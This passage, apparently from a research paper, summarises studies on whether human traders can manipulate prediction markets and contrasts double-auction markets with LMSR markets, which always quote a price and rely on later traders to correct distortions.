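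Reviews by Chen and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether human traders can manipulate markets. Hansen and colleagues found evidence of successful manipulation in political stock markets, but Camerer's field experiment with racetrack betting and a laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter suggested that markets can withstand it. According to the reviews, these studies examined double auctions, in which traders buy from and sell to one another. An attacker in a double auction needs other people to take the opposite side of its trades, whereas an LMSR market always offers a price and relies on later traders to correct any distortion.
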